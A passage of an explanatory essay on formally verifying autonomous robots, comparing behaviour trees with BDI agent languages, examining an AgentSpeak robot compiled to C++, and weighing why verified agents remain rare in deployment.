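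    Sequence: obstacle?  stop
    Sequence: path?      follow_path
```

The program sends a signal through the tree at regular intervals, and each node returns a status of succeeded, failed or still running. As in Gwendolen, the order of the lines determines their priority.

Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, searched GitHub for open-source ROS projects that used either notation. After filtering, they had 620 projects with state machines and 169 with behaviour trees. Use of the two behaviour-tree libraries they studied grew almost tenfold between 2018 and 2021. They suggest this was partly because ROS 2 made behaviour trees the main way to customise navigation. Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles, also adopted them.

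The study didn't count BDI programs, so it gives no direct comparison. It is also weak evidence about commercial robots. The researchers examined 43 projects in detail and attributed only four to companies, and most of the rest were research projects or had no clear origin. Still, no BDI language has a comparable place in the standard ROS software.

Behaviour trees still need exact definitions. In BehaviorTree.CPP, one of the libraries in the study, an ordinary fallback node returns to the action that is still running without rechecking the earlier lines. If `follow_path` takes ten seconds and an obstacle appears after one, the robot doesn't respond to it for the remaining nine. A tree with a reactive fallback node looks almost the same, but it is safe because it checks for the obstacle every time.

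A tool can find this fault if it knows the library's rules. Researchers at Vanderbilt University published such a tool in 2022, BehaVerify, which translates behaviour trees for the model checker nuXmv. The harder problem is that the tree is only part of the program. Ghzouli and colleagues point out that much of the program's behaviour is defined in the C++ or Python code of individual nodes, and that the libraries leave concurrency largely to the user. A checker that reads only the tree will miss decisions made inside the nodes.

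The choice of agent language seems to be the weakest of the three explanations. If all robot engineers switched to a BDI language, verifiers could check the decisions of many more robots, but most of those robots already operate in warehouses, factories and laboratories without such proofs. The switch would improve the evidence for them without making a new kind of robot deployable. Model checkers can also handle state machines and behaviour trees, as well as BDI programs.

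### AgentSpeak on a small robot

Java-based BDI frameworks don't run on microcontrollers, which has kept agents off very small robots. In *Embedding Autonomous Agents in Resource-Constrained Robotic Platforms*, Halakou, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) solved this by translating an AgentSpeak program into C++. Their agent steered a two-wheeled robot, the Pololu 3pi+ 2040, through a maze of lines on the floor. The compiled program used about 16 kB of the microcontroller's 264 kB of working memory.

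Reasoning speed is clearly not an obstacle for this robot. It reached the exit in 59 seconds and 287 reasoning cycles. Updating beliefs and selecting a plan took an average of 0.028 milliseconds per cycle and a maximum of 0.175.

The third phase of the cycle, carrying out an action, was much slower. It took 197 milliseconds on average and up to 3.7 seconds, because a single action drives the robot along a whole segment of the maze. The phases run one after another, so the agent can't form a new belief until the action ends. At 10 centimetres per second, a robot would travel up to 37 centimetres before its agent registered an obstacle, unless the C++ code behind the action also checked for one. A proof that the agent "eventually" stops would not reveal this delay.

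Translation to C++ removes the Java virtual machine and general interpreter that complicate certification, but a proof about the AgentSpeak source then depends on the translator and its runtime library. Halakou and colleagues don't report a proof that these preserve the program's behaviour, and their framework builds on a simplified variant of Jason. Their own program shows why the details matter:

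```
+!handle_intersection <-
    check_situation; !!make_decision; !!solve_maze.
```

The operator `!!` starts a goal as a separate intention, so at each junction the agent gets one intention to choose a turn and another to continue through the maze. If the second ran first, the robot could drive on before turning. Halakou and colleagues write that a new intention "typically" starts at once, and the order was evidently right in their demonstration. But the order in which intentions run can differ between implementations of AgentSpeak. If it differs between the checker and the C++ library, a proof from the checker doesn't apply to the library.

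The plan also starts `solve_maze` again after every decision, including the decision to stop at the exit. Nothing in the printed source ends this loop, although the C++ function behind `stop` may do so. A verifier working from the source alone could therefore fail to prove that the robot stays at the exit, even if the real robot does.

Engineers could close the gap by proving the translator correct once for all programs, or by comparing each source program with its translation. They could also check the generated code directly, which would leave the AgentSpeak source out of the proof. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* mentions bounded model checkers for C and Java, which search a program's runs up to a fixed length.

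### What specification languages can express

The language engineers use to write requirements may be a more serious limitation than the agent's programming language. UPPAAL handles deadlines and PRISM handles probabilities, but it is harder to combine time and probability with beliefs and goals in a single requirement.

Perception is harder to specify. Farrell and colleagues compare two mistakes a driving system could make about a give-way sign. Reading it as a stop sign causes an unnecessary stop, but reading it as a 30 mph limit could send the car straight into a junction. A requirement of 99% accuracy counts both mistakes equally. Engineers can set a separate limit for each mistake, but only for those they have thought of. The workshop report also describes a system that detects a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. The requirement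 has to cover the scene as well as the detection of people in images, because the detector was correct that the image showed a person.

Researchers are adapting spatial logics to this problem and have proposed a logic for the boxes that detectors draw around objects. Such logics would let engineers specify more exactly what the camera software must report, but they would not make the software more likely to meet that specification.

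Social norms raise a different problem. Farrell and colleagues use the label SLEEC for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, and one of their examples is a robot that politely lets people pass when that is culturally appropriate. An engineer could write

□(B person_waiting ∧ B narrow_corridor → A give_way)

and AJPF could check it. But the formula doesn't settle how narrow the corridor has to be, or whether a nurse with an emergency trolley and a visitor deserve the same treatment. People have to agree on the norm before any language can express it.

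### Methodology: asking the right question

The strongest evidence that methodology is a barrier comes from checks in which the tool worked correctly but the formula, model or assumption it was given was wrong. Examples are the satellite team's printed formula, which has "and" instead of "or", the printed Safe-ROS environment model, which has no obstacles, and the cruise-control team's assumption about the driver's pedal. A faster checker would not have caught any of these errors.

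FRET addresses part of the problem by giving each requirement a fixed structure. For the two-rule robot, an engineer might write:

```
in patrol mode, whenever obstacle the robot shall
within 1 second satisfy stopped
```

A requirement in FRET has separate places for the mode, condition, component, timing and response, so a reviewer can see at once whether it includes a deadline. If the engineer leaves the timing out, FRET defaults to "eventually", so a person still has to catch the omission. FRET also can't reveal a hazard if nobody wrote a requirement for it.

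Farrell and colleagues recommend that engineers consult the people a system affects as well as its buyers and operators, and involve machine-learning specialists early so that the requirements are realistic. They also want requirements to cover uncertainty and testability explicitly, because engineers often lack a complete record of real-world facts to judge the system against.

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, by Matt Luckcuck, responds to the lack of guidance with five recipes for verifying parts or aspects of an autonomous system. He drew them from published examples and described them generically so that engineers can reuse them. The paper's advice covers the whole life of a system, from writing exact requirements and checking designs against them to generating software from verified specifications and monitoring it in operation. It recommends using symbolic methods for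 high-level decisions in safety-critical systems and limiting learned components to the tasks that suit them, within an architecture that keeps their errors from spreading.

Recipes show an engineer how others have solved a similar problem. They don't establish when the evidence is sufficient, and nobody seems to have measured whether teams that follow them find more faults. Choosing a technique is still partly guesswork, as the pylon-drone comparison showed. The workshop group that scored the case studies did not publish comparable scores for techniques.

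### Reusing a proof after a change

Farrell and colleagues list several kinds of change that can invalidate earlier evidence: new operating conditions, new laws, experience with the deployed system, and shifts in what society accepts. They call for methods that recheck only what a change affects.

The two-rule robot shows why this is hard. Suppose an engineer adds a third plan at the end of the list:

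```
+!patrol [achieve] : { B battery_low } <- turn_round; drive_home;
```

The new plan can invalidate the old proof, even though the agent considers that plan only if it believes there is neither an obstacle nor a path. The plan has two steps, so if an obstacle appears while the robot is turning round, the agent is already committed and may issue `drive_home` before it chooses again. The requirement that the robot eventually stops can still hold, but the stricter requirement that it stops in the same cycle fails.

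The simplest way to re-verify this program after a change is to run AJPF again. Contracts limit how much of a whole robot must be verified again, because the proofs about the planner and the battery monitor still apply if the changed agent still meets its contract. But if the robot moves to a building with glass doors, the contract for its vision system may no longer hold, even though nobody has changed any code.

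If engineers and regulators agreed on how to choose properties, test environment models and judge the resulting evidence, the machine most likely to benefit would be a nuclear inspection robot with a small supervisor like the Safe-ROS agent. AJPF can already check the agent, and the robot is a commercial product. Farrell and colleagues write that the nuclear industry makes limited use of AI because it is difficult to demonstrate safety for specific operations. The supervisor would still need its own sensors and computer, but engineers know how to provide those. A household robot would benefit much less, because an agreed method would not make its camera reliable.

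### A timetable from the research community

Farrell and colleagues' workshop met in June 2024 and published its report in June 2026. Three groups of participants filled in blank roadmaps, which the report combines into a list of goals:

| Period | Goals |
|---|---|
| 0–10 years | Benchmark case studies, standard terminology, scoring rubrics, templates for evidence |
| 10–20 years | Contract languages for components, generation of monitors, reusable patterns for assurance cases, tools that work together |
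| Over 20 years | Systems that verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, certified systems that combine learning with explicit rules |

The early goals are mostly about methodology. Contract languages and compatible tools come later, which suggests that the participants didn't expect to solve the language and tool problems quickly.

Some of the roadmap's later goals are closer than they sound. Engineers can already write contracts for ROS components and generate monitors from them, as VANDA does. The roadmap refers to more demanding versions, such as contracts that capture the uncertainty specific to autonomous systems and monitors for systems that change over time. The existing versions may be enough for a fixed agent in a restricted area.

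The periods also have no probabilities attached. The workshop had 30 participants. Nearly all the people the report names work at universities, only one lists a company, and none lists a regulator. They are well placed to judge research problems, but less so to predict when regulators will accept the results. The discussions took place before most of the recent progress in automated proof, so the estimates for tools may be too pessimistic.

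### Rival explanations

A shortage of skills may explain more than tools, languages or methodology do. It topped the list in the 2020 survey, and the inspection rover's assurance case took four formal-methods experts to produce. The research community is also divided. According to Farrell and colleagues, people who build agents and robots tend not to be fully aware of what formal methods offer, while formal-methods workshops often lack industrial-scale examples. Training would help with both the shortage and the divide, and language models may reduce how much training engineers need. But skilled teams have already verified several agents that have not entered service, so a lack of skills can't be the whole explanation.

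Cost is harder to assess. Of the 130 experts, 58.5% thought formal methods pay for themselves in the medium and long term, but this was opinion, not accounting data. A manager might also reasonably prefer simulation. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulator could reproduce 32 of the 33 bugs from a robot's field test, which is a good argument for simulating first. However, the study covered only bugs that a field test could reveal, and system testing had missed the deadlock on Deep Space 1.

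The lack of benchmarks makes the cost question difficult to settle. Araujo and colleagues found no consolidated benchmarks for several types of autonomous system, and many of the papers they reviewed had no rigorous measure of how well their technique worked. An annual competition for agent programs, like the one for neural-network verification, would show buyers which tools find which faults and how long they take. That would help them choose methods, but the lack of benchmarks alone is not keeping any robot from being deployed.

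Regulators' caution is partly a problem of methodology. Participants at the workshop expected that convincing regulators would take significant time. Some of that delay is institutional, but some is a reasonable response to proofs whose assumptions are hard to judge. Agreed templates for evidence would reduce only the second kind of delay.

The market may also be moving away from explicit rules. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in 2024, replaced over 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving with a single neural network. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into robot movements. If controllers like these become standard, there will be fewer agent programs to verify, however good the tools are. Ghzouli and colleagues' data end in 2021,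 too early to show whether robot developers are making the same change.

This last explanation applies less to supervisors. A company that replaces its hand-written controller with a neural network loses rules that engineers could inspect, so it has more reason to add a small rule-based supervisor that can stop the machine. Demand for verified agents could therefore shift from main controllers to supervisors.
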